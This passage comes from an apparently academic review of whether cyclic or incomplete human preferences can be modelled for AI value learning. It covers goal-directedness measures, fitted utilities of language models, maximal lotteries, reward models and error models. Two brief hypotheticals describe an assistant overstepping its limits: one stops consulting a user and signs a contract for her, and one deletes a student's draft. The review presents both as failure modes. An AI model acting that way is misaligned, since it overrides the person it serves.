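The philosopher John Broome looked for a principled limit in *Weighing Goods* (1991). His character Maurice prefers Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him, and prefers staying at home to Rome because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because staying when he could have gone to the mountains would be cowardly.

Maurice can deny that his preferences are circular. Staying at home after turning down the mountains is cowardly, and staying at home after turning down Rome isn't, so he can count them as different outcomes. He can then rank all four outcomes consistently, from best to worst: home without cowardice, Rome, the mountains, and home with cowardice. Filipović, in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, describes how philosophers often use this kind of redescription to protect transitivity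 from counterexamples. Broome worried that it always works, because if any difference can separate two outcomes, transitivity rules out no pattern of choices.

Broome's solution was to treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Gustafsson relied on a similar rule when he refused to let the professor count "having paid for nothing" as a separate outcome. Under this rule Maurice may well count as consistent, since cowardice seems a reasonable thing to care about. The eater probably doesn't, since soup is no better or worse for having been on the menu with curry. The rule is principled, but we have to decide what it is rational to care about before we can use it to test anyone for consistency.

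Broome meant this as an argument against moderate Humeanism, the view that any coherent set of preferences is rationally acceptable. Mamou defends that view in *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory*. On his account, standard decision theory assumes that the description of a decision already captures everything relevant to the agent, and it takes the list of outcomes as given.

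For value learning, relevance to the person seems the better limit, because the aim is to serve that person, not an idea of what they ought to care about. Under this limit, some preferences still count as circular. If the eater says it doesn't matter to her what else was on the menu, her preferences really are circular. A polite guest who never takes the largest slice of cake would say that the other slices do matter, so the guest's choices need not be inconsistent. However, this limit depends on people knowing and reporting what matters to them, which we can't learn from their choices alone.

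### Earning the description

Another reply to Shah keeps the outcomes as they are and focuses on what a utility function is useful for. The forum post *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts his argument as technically sound, but holds that it misses a connection: if modelling something as a maximiser is a good idea for you, its behaviour will seem goal-directed to you. By this criterion, we can justifiably say that an agent has a utility function when the function predicts its behaviour better, or describes it more briefly, than the alternatives do. Shah's $U$ fails this test because we would already have to know everything the agent would do in order to write it down.

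The criterion comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. From the *physical stance*, we apply the laws of physics to its parts. From the *design stance*, we assume that it works as its designer intended, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at seven. From the *intentional stance*, we work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will do whatever best serves those wants. For Dennett, to have beliefs and desires is to be reliably predictable from the intentional stance. Saying that a lectern wants to stay in the lecture hall and believes it is already in the best possible place wouldn't help us predict anything about the lectern that we couldn't predict already.

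The intentional stance works well for the chess player. Because we know he wants to win, we can predict that he will take a free queen in a position he has never seen before, which we couldn't predict from a list of his past moves. The stance fails at the trap because we assume he will find a sensible move, so we have to add that he overlooks long diagonals. Even with that addition, the description is far shorter than a list of what he would do in every position, and it explains why he keeps losing money to his opponents.

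### Putting a number on it

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a formula. In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end, equally likely to be on the left or the right. It goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. To measure how goal-directed it is, we do the following:

1. We choose a decision and a utility function to test. The decision is whether to go left or right, and the function gives +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
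2. For each level of success that a mouse could achieve, we find the most random behaviour that achieves it. This avoids assuming anything about the mouse except how well it does. The result is a family of behaviours in which the probability of decision $d$, when the cheese is at $s$, is
$$\pi_\beta(d \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta\, U(d,s)}}{\sum_{d'} e^{\beta\, U(d',s)}}.$$
When $\beta$ is 0 the mouse moves at random, and when $\beta$ is very large it almost always gets the cheese.
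3. We pick the $\beta$ that best predicts the real mouse. Here it is $\ln 2$, which gives exactly 80%.
4. We take the average logarithm of the probability that this prediction gave to what the mouse did, and subtract the same average for a prediction of pure chance:
$$0.8\ln 0.8 + 0.2\ln 0.2 - \ln 0.5 \approx -0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.$$

A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because a negative $\beta$ predicts it perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues note that one can instead give such behaviour a negative score.

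A bad chess player can score above zero because the family covers every level of competence. But the formula assigns lower probability to serious mistakes than to minor ones, and he loses to the trap every week. He would therefore score lower than someone who lost as often through scattered small errors, even though anyone who knows his habits could predict him more easily than the other player.

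The same measure can be worked out for the eater. Suppose we offer her two of the three meals at a time, each pair equally often, and she always follows her circle. We then look for the utility function over meals that predicts her best. Whatever numbers we try, the differences

$$u(\text{curry})-u(\text{pasta}),\quad u(\text{pasta})-u(\text{soup}),\quad u(\text{soup})-u(\text{curry})$$

add up to zero, so we can't make one choice look more likely without making another look less likely. Since logarithms penalise a confident wrong prediction more than they reward a confident right one, the best we can do is to set all three differences to zero and predict coin flips. She scores 0, exactly like someone who picks meals at random. If the function may also depend on what else was on the menu, she scores the full 0.69.

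Now suppose that half the time we offer her a choice between a meal and no dinner, and she always takes the meal. A function that rates the three meals equally, and far above going hungry, predicts these choices perfectly and does no better than chance on her choices among the three meals. Her score is about 0.35, half the maximum. By this measure, she is pursuing dinner, although she isn't pursuing anything when she chooses among the three meals.

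When nobody knows what an agent's goal might be, MacDermott and colleagues search a class of utility functions for the one that predicts its behaviour best. That function needn't be the agent's real goal. In one of their experiments, they optimised an agent to reach a target area in a small grid world while avoiding a cliff. As they enlarged the target area, the score for the agent's actual reward function fell, because more ways of behaving would have succeeded. The best score across all the functions stayed high, because the agent always headed for the nearest target squares and a function that rewarded only those squares predicted its behaviour better than its actual reward function did. An AI system that inferred people's values only from how well they predicted behaviour could make the same mistake, and conclude that someone who always shops at the nearest supermarket cares about that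 supermarket in particular.

The triviality problem also returns if the utility function may depend on the agent's own actions, because every agent that doesn't act randomly then gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by excluding actions and using only variables such as the agent's position or whether it gets the cheese. They admit that the result depends heavily on this choice, and that a low score may mean only that the variables leave out what the agent cares about.

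In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) see a more basic difficulty, which is that several goals can predict the same behaviour. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and it might or might not want cheese it could only eat later. These are different goals, but in a simple maze they all predict the same behaviour. Looking inside the system may not help either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance, although the networks were very simple and other classifiers might have succeeded. Since Dennett's view allows several equally good interpretations of one system, Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that such a score measures how well a model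 fits a system, rather than an objective property of the system.

Rajcic and Søgaard are right that the score is relative to a model, but this doesn't make it arbitrary. If we assume that only the meal counts, it is a fact about the eater that no utility function predicts her choices among the three meals better than chance. Someone who thinks the menu matters will get a different score, and can say exactly why. Rajcic and Søgaard don't reject such measures, but they want researchers to state the assumptions openly and use the measures only where the assumptions hold.

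### Utilities fitted to language models

Researchers have also applied the predictive criterion to AI systems. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs drawn from 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The models had to say which they preferred. The researchers put each question with the options in both orders and pooled the answers. They then fitted a *Thurstonian* model, which treats the utility of each outcome as varying randomly around a mean. If outcome A has mean $m_A$ and variance $v_A$, and outcome B has mean $m_B$ and variance $v_B$, the probability of choosing A over B is

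$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{m_A-m_B}{\sqrt{v_A+v_B}}\right).$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap between the two means into a probability (50% if there is no gap).

Fit was measured by test accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the fitted utilities correctly predicted the option that the language model chose more often. Accuracy rose steadily with model size. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly sampled sets of three outcomes formed a cycle. If the preference in each pair had been fixed at random, about a quarter of the sets would have formed one. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models and four topics: religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the held-out choices on average, and no model fell below 88.9% on any topic.

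The fitted utilities compress the answers impressively. There are 124,750 possible pairs of 500 outcomes, and 1,000 numbers (a mean and a variance for each outcome) reproduce most of the answers. But a model that always preferred the longer description would fit a utility function perfectly, and nobody would say that it valued length. The fitted utilities would be better evidence of values if they also predicted other behaviour. Mazeika and colleagues tested this with open questions, such as which painting from a particular museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. That is far better than chance when there are many paintings, but it leaves a lot unexplained, and *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* refers to a "utility-behavior gap" in its subtitle.

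The utilities may also depend on how researchers ask. Pooling the two orders of the options hides some of this dependence, because a model that always picks the first option then looks indifferent. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) examines a subtler form of it. Suppose a language model flags a medical scan whenever it puts the chance of disease above 20%. This implies that it treats missing a disease as four times as bad as a false alarm, since $0.8/0.2 = 4$. But if a different prompt leads it to put the chance at a third for the same borderline scan, the implied ratio drops to two, although its decisions are the same. The researchers compare the ratios they get when they ask for probabilities with and without stating how bad each error is.

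Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked language models to estimate what a person would pay. If someone would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another, a $10 payment should make them indifferent to swapping the two. They concluded that a single utility function can't faithfully summarise the models' answers. This finding doesn't contradict Mazeika and colleagues, because the models were judging a person's preferences rather than expressing their own. It may matter more for value learning, because developers already use such judgements to estimate what a user wants.

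A utility function can evidently describe a language model's answers to one kind of question well and its answers to another kind poorly. Lichtenstein and Slovic found much the same in people, who chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the long shot. By the predictive criterion, it makes sense to speak of utilities within the range of situations where they predict well, and anyone who does so should state that range.

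### Values that depend on the situation

Some people doubt that any final goal lies behind this variation. *Shard theory*, a hypothesis from online discussions of AI safety, holds that people and other learning systems have many separate values. Each value is a learned influence on decisions, and it is strongest in situations similar to those where acting on it was rewarded. For example, a man may be generous in the pub and stingy at the office. According to shard theory, the two settings activate different values, and he has no fixed set of weights for money and friendship that produces both behaviours.

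We can give him a single utility function by including the setting, "in the pub" or "at the office", in the description of each outcome. But the two views make different predictions about cases nobody has observed yet. If he has one fixed goal, he should look for new means to the same end in an unfamiliar place, and we could predict his behaviour from his goal and his beliefs. If his values depend on the situation, what he pursues should depend on which familiar situation the new one resembles. A colleague's retirement party at the office is a good test, since the fixed-goal view gives us no reason to expect him to be more generous just because the room feels like a pub.

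They also disagree about the effects of intelligence and reflection. If people have a fixed goal but pursue it badly, thinking harder should make their choices more consistent across situations. Supporters of shard theory don't expect this. They think most people would refuse a pill that turned them into maximisers of a single utility function, because it would destroy much of what they now value.

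Animal research gives some support to the idea of behaviour without a final goal. Rajcic and Søgaard cite El-Gaby and colleagues, who found that the brains of mice track progress through a task. The mice can therefore reach a goal without explicitly representing it. But people do keep some aims across very different situations. Someone who has given up smoking may resist a cigarette in the pub, at work and at home, although each of these places used to encourage the habit. Shard theory can explain this by adding a value that is active almost everywhere, but it then predicts much the same behaviour in that part of life as a fixed goal would.

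An AI system that learned the man's values only at the office would predict his choices badly in the pub. With data from both places, it might predict them very well and still be unable to determine whether it should book him the cheap restaurant or the one his friends would enjoy.

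## Choosing for someone whose preferences are cyclic or incomplete

Someone without a utility function may still need help choosing. The graduate who can't rank law against music has to take one job or the other, and the eater with circular tastes still has to pick a dinner. Step 3 of the irregularity objection, read as a claim about the AI, implies that an assistant can't help either of them, because no option is better for them than another. Economists and voting theorists have worked out several rules for such cases, which differ mainly in how many options they exclude and how often they conflict with what the person would have chosen.

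### Options that nothing beats

An option is best if the person considers it at least as good as every available alternative. When no option is best, an assistant can look for a *maximal option*, which is one where the person doesn't prefer any available alternative to it. The person may be unable to compare a maximal option with some of the alternatives.

Suppose the graduate can enter either career at either of two salaries, and her preferences fit two utility functions, one that puts security first and one that puts music first:

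| Job | Security first | Music first |
|---|---|---|
| law at $61,000 | 10 | 4 |
| law at $60,000 | 9 | 3 |
| orchestra at full salary | 5 | 9 |
| orchestra at $1,000 less | 4 | 8 |

She prefers one job to another when both functions score it higher. The assistant can therefore rule out the lower-paid job in each career, but it can't rule out either career, because one function scores law higher and the other scores the orchestra higher. Although no job on the list is best for her, an assistant that accepted $60,000 for her when the firm was offering $61,000 would have made a mistake by her own standards.

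If a person's strict preferences contain no cycle, any finite list of options contains a maximal one. We can find it by starting with any option and moving to a preferred one whenever there is one. Without a cycle, we never return to an option we have left, so we eventually run out of moves.

A set of utility functions can describe anyone who satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms apart from completeness. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, proved this with a slightly stronger version of continuity, for any finite list of outcomes and many infinite ones. For such a person there is a set $U$ of utility functions such that, for any two lotteries $p$ and $q$,

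$$p \succsim q \quad\text{if and only if}\quad E_p(u) \ge E_q(u)\ \text{ for every } u \text{ in } U,$$

where $p \succsim q$ means that she likes $p$ at least as much as $q$, and $E_p(u)$ is the expected value of $u$ under $p$. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had seen that something like this was possible, but they called it "a more complicated and less satisfactory set-up" and didn't pursue it.

The functions also apply to lotteries, so they can exclude some compromises. Suppose a music publisher offers the graduate a job in its contracts department, which scores 6 on both functions. Neither law at $61,000 nor the orchestra at full salary beats this job on both functions, so it is maximal if she must pick a job outright. But a coin flip between those two jobs has expected scores of 7.5 and 6.5, which beat the publisher's job on both. A stricter rule accepts only options that score highest on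 at least one function, so it excludes the publisher's job even without the coin flip. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, describe both rules as ways a rational person might choose.

An assistant could also use a single utility function. Dubra and colleagues showed that anyone covered by their theorem has at least one that agrees with all their preferences and fills in the gaps. For the graduate, we could give security a weight of 0.55 and music a weight of 0.45, so that law at $61,000 scores 7.3 and the orchestra at full salary scores 6.8. An assistant that maximises this function will always pick a maximal option, so it never goes against her preferences. But the function doesn't distinguish her preferences from the comparisons we filled in. The one-point gap between the two law salaries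 reflects a preference she holds, but the half-point gap between the careers comes from our choice of weights.

### Forced answers

Benavoli and colleagues argue that making people pick one of two options, as developers usually do, makes rational people look irrational. They model someone with two utility functions who, when forced to choose between options she can't compare, averages the functions using whatever weight she has in mind at that moment. If the graduate's weight on security averages 0.55, with a standard deviation of 0.1, she picks law at $61,000 over the orchestra at full salary whenever the weight is above one half, which is about 69% of the time. She always picks the higher of the two law salaries, because both functions rank it higher and no weighting can reverse that.

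More generally, let $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ be the amounts by which $x$ outscores $y$ on the two functions, $t$ the average weight on the first, and $\tau$ the standard deviation of that weight. The probability that she picks $x$ is then approximately

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{t\,\Delta_1 + (1-t)\,\Delta_2}{\tau\,|\Delta_1-\Delta_2|}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative normal distribution. This looks like the usual formula for someone who has one utility function and makes random errors, so an AI system that expects one function will take her wavering for error.

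Such a system might then stop consulting her. Benavoli and colleagues study an assistant that can carry out a plan, do nothing, or let the person decide. If the assistant is certain of her utility function and believes that she makes errors, it expects her to do worse than it would, so it never lets her decide. It would treat the times she picked the orchestra as errors and sign the contract with the law firm.

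Benavoli and colleagues let people answer that they can't compare two options, and have the assistant learn several utility functions. If the person is rational, no plan does better on every function than letting her decide. This guarantee is weaker than the one for a single function, where letting a rational person decide is always optimal for an assistant unsure what she wants. With several functions, there may also be no plan that does better on every function than acting at once. In their model, the assistant takes no action when it can't compare its options.

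The paper calls the present method of collecting preferences "flawed from the start", which goes further than its proof. The proof shows what happens if people settle hard choices with a shifting weight, but gives no evidence that they do. Ordinary forced choices could also reveal the problem. If errors of one typical size explained the graduate's wavering between the careers, she would also pick the lower law salary about 16% of the time, but she never does. An assistant that checked for such patterns could notice that she has two standards.

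### Several agents in one person

Dubra and colleagues point out that a set of utility functions can also describe a group whose members must all agree. A commenter on *What are we assuming about utility functions?* similarly suggested that an AI could treat an inconsistent person as a committee. We could imagine the graduate as a cautious agent and a musical agent, each with a veto. With vetoes alone, they settle no more than maximality does, but they may reach a decision if they can bargain.

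In 1950, John Nash proposed resolving such bargains by choosing the option or lottery with the highest product of the agents' gains, where each gain is measured from what happens if they fail to agree. This suits utility functions, whose units are arbitrary, because doubling every score on one function doubles every product and leaves the choice unchanged.

If the graduate would otherwise have no job, the starting point scores 4 and 3. Law at $61,000 then gives gains of 6 and 1, and the orchestra at full salary gives gains of 1 and 6, so both products are 6. A coin flip between them gives gains of 3.5 and 3.5 and a product of 12.25, the highest available. But if she already works at the law firm for $60,000, the cautious agent refuses any lottery with more than a 20% chance of the orchestra, and the best bargain is the raise to $61,000. The result therefore depends heavily on the starting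 point, and it isn't obvious why her preferences about careers should count for less because she started in law.

The outcome of the bargain also depends on who is on the committee. We could add a third agent whose utility function weights security nine times as heavily as music. The committee would still represent exactly the same preferences, because the third agent agrees whenever the first two do. But if she starts without a job, the bargain would now give her about a 71% chance of law instead of 50%. An assistant can't tell from her preferences which committee is the right one.

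### Choices that never reverse

An assistant may have only a record of what someone chose, and no utility functions. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, proposed a rule for economists in this position. Under their rule, $x$ is *unambiguously chosen* over $y$ if the person never chooses $y$ when $x$ is available. When someone's choices are consistent, the rule amounts to ordinary revealed preference. When they aren't, it keeps only the comparisons the person never contradicts.

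We can apply the rule to the eater, who picks curry over pasta, pasta over soup, and soup over curry. Suppose she always picks curry when all three are on the menu. She never chooses pasta when curry is available, so the rule ranks curry above pasta. She never chooses soup when pasta is available, so it ranks pasta above soup. But she chooses soup over curry when those are the only two options, and curry over soup when pasta is there as well, so the rule leaves curry and soup unranked. Her cyclic preferences become an incomplete ranking. From the full menu, the assistant should bring curry, because it is the only meal not ranked below another.

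The rule can never produce a cycle if she chooses something from every menu. Suppose it ranked each of several options above the next, and the last above the first. If we offered her all of them at once, she would choose nothing, because she never chooses an option when the one ranked above it is available. This contradicts the assumption.

Bernheim and Rangel describe their rule as the most discerning one that never overrules a choice. They admit it leaves some options unranked and suggest refining it. The rule can also be wrong about what someone prefers.

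*Price-Based Attention and Welfare* (2025) cites a 2012 model of limited attention in which an analyst who followed the rule would infer people's preferences incorrectly. For example, a shopper who never looks at the bottom shelf never buys the tea there, so the rule may rank the tea at eye level above it, even if she would prefer the tea on the bottom shelf.

### Options in a circle

Suppose an assistant knows only how the eater chooses between two meals at a time, and the menu has all three meals plus burnt toast, which she likes less than any of them. No option is maximal, since she prefers something else to each. In the 1970s the political theorist Thomas Schwartz argued that a rational person in this position may choose from what is now called the *top cycle*. In the simplest case, this is the smallest group of options such that she prefers nothing outside the group to anything inside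 it. Here the group is curry, pasta and soup, so the assistant may bring any of those but not the toast. A cycle among her top preferences therefore doesn't make every option equally good for her.

Schwartz's rule sometimes permits too many options. The professor with the three contracts prefers the full professorship to the same job with a dollar less, but she prefers even the lower-paid version to the associate professorship. The lower-paid version is therefore part of her cycle, and all four options are in the top cycle. An assistant that followed the rule could let the dean pay her a dollar less and give her nothing in return.

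A stricter rule removes this option by excluding any option that another *covers*. One option covers another if she prefers it to the other and to everything the other beats. The full professorship covers the full professorship minus a dollar because the latter beats only the associate professorship, which the full professorship also beats. None of the three original contracts covers another, so the assistant may choose any of them.

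Treating her as a committee gives the same result. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) drops the assumptions of completeness, transitivity and continuity, and represents the resulting preferences using coalitions of utility functions. In a simple case, the professor would have three parts, each with a consistent ranking of the contracts, and any two could outvote the third. Their votes can produce her circle. But all three parts prefer to keep the dollar, so paying it for nothing is worse for her by every standard she has. Many different committees would produce the same circle, though, so an assistant would need more than her choices among the contracts to tell which one describes her.

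### A lottery that no option beats

The top cycle ignores how often someone prefers each option. Suppose a diner chooses A over B 80% of the time, B over C 70% of the time, and C over A 60% of the time. A *maximal lottery* uses these percentages to give each option a probability. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to Germain Kreweras in 1965 and Peter Fishburn in 1984.

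To find the lottery, we first take the *margin* of each comparison, which is the share of the time she picks the first option minus the share of the time she picks the second. A's margin over B is 0.6, B's over C is 0.4, and C's over A is 0.2. We then look for probabilities at which every option has an average margin of zero against the lottery. For A and B this means

$$0.6\,p_B - 0.2\,p_C = 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.4\,p_C - 0.6\,p_A = 0.$$

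So $p_C$ is three times $p_B$, and $p_A$ is twice $p_B$. Since the three add up to one, A gets 1/3, B gets 1/6 and C gets 1/2.

We can check this by comparing each option with a meal drawn from the lottery, counting an option against itself as a tie:

| Option | Share of the time she prefers it to the drawn meal |
|---|---|
| A | $\tfrac13(0.5)+\tfrac16(0.8)+\tfrac12(0.4)=0.5$ |
| B | $\tfrac13(0.2)+\tfrac16(0.5)+\tfrac12(0.7)=0.5$ |
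| C | $\tfrac13(0.6)+\tfrac16(0.3)+\tfrac12(0.5)=0.5$ |

No meal beats the lottery more than half the time, and neither does any other lottery, because its win rate is an average of the three meals' win rates. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees that every finite list of options has at least one maximal lottery. So if the diner compares lotteries by these averages, a maximal choice exists even though none of the three meals is maximal.

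However, the lottery is maximal only until the draw. Half the time she gets C, and 70% of the time she would then rather have B. If the assistant keeps offering to swap, it sends her round the cycle again. To avoid this, she has to accept the result of the draw, much as a resolute chooser sticks to a plan.

The lottery can also become less likely to pick an option when her preference for it grows stronger. If she came to choose A over B 90% of the time instead of 80%, the probability of A would fall from 1/3 to 2/7, and the probability of C would rise from 1/2 to 4/7. B is the only option she usually chooses over C, so C gains when B gets weaker. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists this failure, a lack of *monotonicity*, among the rule's drawbacks.

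### Whose circle it is

A circle in pooled answers may not belong to any one person. Maura-Rivero and colleagues give the example of three people ranking colours:

| | Ana | Bob | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | red | green | blue |
| Second | blue | red | green |
| Third | green | blue | red |

Two of the three people prefer red to blue, two prefer blue to green, and two prefer green to red. Each person's own ranking is consistent. The maximal lottery gives each colour a probability of 1/3, which is a fair compromise if they have to share one colour. If they don't, an assistant can give each person their favourite.

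The same applies to the adviser whose ranking of meeting places depends on where she is teaching. A maximal lottery based on her pooled answers would pick the nearest place only a third of the time, whereas an assistant that asked where she was teaching would pick it every day.

Sometimes the percentages are too high for pooling to be the whole explanation. If every answer comes from some strict ranking, the three percentages in a circle can't add up to more than 200%, a rule that Regenwetter and colleagues applied to Tversky's data. For Ana, Bob and Carla they add up to exactly 200%, but the diner's 80%, 70% and 60% add up to 210%. If these figures are exact, her preferences must be circular on at least one occasion in ten.

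### Reward models and Nash learning

Developers of language models face the same choice of rule when they combine many raters' comparisons. The usual reward model, which uses the Bradley–Terry formula, can't reproduce a cycle, but fitting it still produces scores. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that, with unlimited data and no restrictions on the scores, the fitted model ranks responses by their *Borda score*, the average share of comparisons that each one wins.

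If A, B and C are three responses and raters compare each pair equally often, A wins 60% of its comparisons on average, while B and C win 45% each. The best fit gives B and C the same score and puts A $\ln 1.5 \approx 0.41$ higher:

| Comparison | Raters | Bradley–Terry fit |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 80% | 60% |
| B over C | 70% | 50% |
| C over A | 60% | 40% |

The fitted model doesn't capture the cycle in the raters' preferences. It predicts that raters prefer A to C, when most prefer C. A language model trained only to maximise the fitted model's score would always answer A.

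Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced *Nash learning from human feedback*. As Liu and colleagues describe it, developers train a neural network to estimate the probability that people prefer one response to another, rather than to score each response separately. Two language models then play a game in which each wins if people would prefer its response to the other's. At a Nash equilibrium, neither can do better by changing how it answers. In the example, both would answer A a third of the time, B a sixth and C half. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that this kind of training approximates maximal lotteries.

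The two methods also treat near-copies differently. If developers add two paraphrases of C to the list, B's average share of wins rises to 57.5%, because B usually beats C and is now compared with three versions of it. A's share falls to 50%, so B now gets the highest Bradley–Terry score, although nobody's opinion of A or B has changed. Halpern and colleagues consider this a natural problem for language models, which can express one answer in many ways. A maximal lottery divides C's 50% probability among its three versions and leaves the probabilities of A and B unchanged.

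Reward models can also go wrong when preferences don't form a cycle. In another of Maura-Rivero and colleagues' examples, three of five people prefer blue to red and red to green, while the other two prefer red to green and green to blue. Blue beats each of the other colours by three votes to two, but red has the higher Borda score, by seven points to six. Blue would win if green were not on the list, so adding green changes the choice between red and blue, much as a decoy product does in a shop.

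### How often groups go round in circles

If three people rank three responses at random, their majority preferences form a cycle one time in 18. Liu and colleagues proved that when at least three raters each rank all the responses in strict order, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. They assumed that each rater's ranking is drawn at random, though some rankings can be more likely than others.

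A circle somewhere on the list may not matter much. If every rater agrees that one answer is best, it makes little difference whether the majority goes round in circles over three poor ones. Liu and colleagues therefore also studied how often some response beats every other by a majority. For $n$ responses and $m$ raters, they found that the probability of this shrinks roughly in proportion to

$$n^{\,1-m/\lceil m/2\rceil},$$

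where $\lceil m/2\rceil$ is half the number of raters, rounded up. With three raters this is $1/\sqrt{n}$, so a list a hundred times as long makes an overall winner about ten times less likely. When there is no such winner, Nash learning ends up mixing several responses.

These results depend on how random the rankings are. The second requires the model's weights to stay within fixed bounds however long the list gets, which limits how strongly raters can agree. Raters comparing a correct proof with gibberish don't follow anything like that distribution. The results show that circles are likely when people disagree widely about many responses, but not how often circles occur in the data developers use. Because Liu and colleagues modelled every rater as having a strict ranking, the results provide no evidence that individual people have circular preferences.

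### How much the rules leave open

Maximal lotteries mix options when preferences form a cycle, but not when there are only two options. Kim and colleagues object that if one group makes up slightly more than half of the raters, both reward models and Nash learning always choose that group's favourite, and a tiny shift in numbers can switch the choice to the other group's favourite. They want each group's favourite to be chosen roughly in proportion to the group's size.

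Choosing each option as often as it is preferred is a reasonable demand on behalf of groups, since a minority of raters may deserve a share of the answers. It makes less sense within one person, where there is no minority to treat unfairly. Suppose someone wants tea on 80% of mornings and coffee on the rest, and the assistant can't tell which they want on a given morning. If it always brings tea, it is right 80% of the time. If it brings tea on 80% of mornings at random, it is right only $0.8^2+0.2^2=68\%$ of the time.

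The opposite complaint about the other rules is that they exclude too little. Maximality rules out neither of the graduate's careers, and covering rules out none of the professor's three contracts. An assistant that has to act without asking must use something other than their preferences to pick one, such as a coin flip or which option is easiest to undo. That choice is arbitrary, but only among options that their preferences don't rule out.

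One of the pessimists in *What are we assuming about utility functions?* argued that no change can count as an improvement if values are inconsistent. Under Bernheim and Rangel's rule, this is true of someone who has at some time contradicted every one of her choices. The rule then ranks no options, so it gives an assistant no basis for rejecting even a bad one. The claim is also true of a committee that requires unanimity and has a member for every possible ranking, since its members would never all prefer one option to another.

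Ordinary inconsistency is much more limited than that. The eater's cycle removes the comparison between curry and soup but leaves the other two comparisons in place. Tversky's participants had cyclic preferences among gambles that differed little in expected value, but we have no reason to doubt that they preferred any of the gambles to losing $100. Even someone who has contradicted each of her choices at some point may have done so rarely. If she chooses one option over another 80% of the time, a maximal lottery can use that margin, and it lacks any margin to use only when she is evenly split on every pair.

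But a rule that uses frequencies will sometimes overrule her choices, while one that never does so can become much less informative after a single mistake. If the graduate once accidentally ticked the box for $60,000 when $61,000 was on offer, Bernheim and Rangel's rule would no longer rank the higher salary as better for her.

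## Inferring preferences from choices that contain errors

The graduate who accidentally ticked the box for $60,000 still had the same preferences about money, so an assistant that knew about the slip would ignore the tick. One reply to the irregularity objection treats inconsistency in general as this kind of mistake. It holds that people have a stable utility function but sometimes fail to act on it, so an AI system could recover the function by allowing for the failures. To do this, the system needs an *error model*, an assumption about how a person's choices deviate from their preferences.

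### Noisy choice

The most common error model makes the probability of choosing an option proportional to $e^{b\,u}$, where $u$ is the option's utility and $b$ measures how reliably the person picks what they like best:

$$P(x) = \frac{e^{b\,u(x)}}{\sum_{y} e^{b\,u(y)}}.$$

Machine-learning researchers call this *Boltzmann rationality*. MacDermott and colleagues fitted the same formula to the mouse, and the one that developers fit to raters' comparisons is the special case with two options and $b = 1$. Suppose an eater assigns curry a utility of 1, pasta 0.7 and soup 0, and has all three on the menu:

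| Meal | Utility | Chosen when $b=1$ | Chosen when $b=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| curry | 1 | 47% | 81% |
| pasta | 0.7 | 35% | 18% |
| soup | 0 | 17% | 0.5% |

The model reproduces the kind of wavering that Tversky assumed, and it makes mistakes more common when two options are close in value. At $b = 5$, she often chooses pasta but hardly ever soup.

Only the product of $b$ and $u$ affects the probabilities, so doubling $b$ and halving every utility leaves them unchanged. We therefore can't tell from her choices whether she cares a little and chooses carefully or cares a lot and chooses carelessly. Her ranking of the meals is the same either way, but the difference matters if an assistant has to weigh her wishes against someone else's.

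The noisy-choice model works less well when errors follow a pattern. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets smoking. If such a person smokes on 90% of days, the model with $b=1$ puts smoking $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$ units above not smoking. More data would only make this estimate more precise. The model could predict his behaviour very well and still be wrong about what he values.

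*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several sleepless nights. Most people would say that she underestimated the work. But the noisy-choice model treats her error as random noise, which is equally likely to push her in either direction, so it can't be used to determine whether she wanted to finish earlier than she did or even later. A model that assumed she was impatient could do worse by inferring that she enjoys writing through the night. An assistant that relied on this inference might delete her draft so that she could enjoy writing it again.

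The formula can't account for the decoy effect either, because it implies that adding an option to the menu can only lower the probability of choosing each of the others.

### False beliefs and temptation

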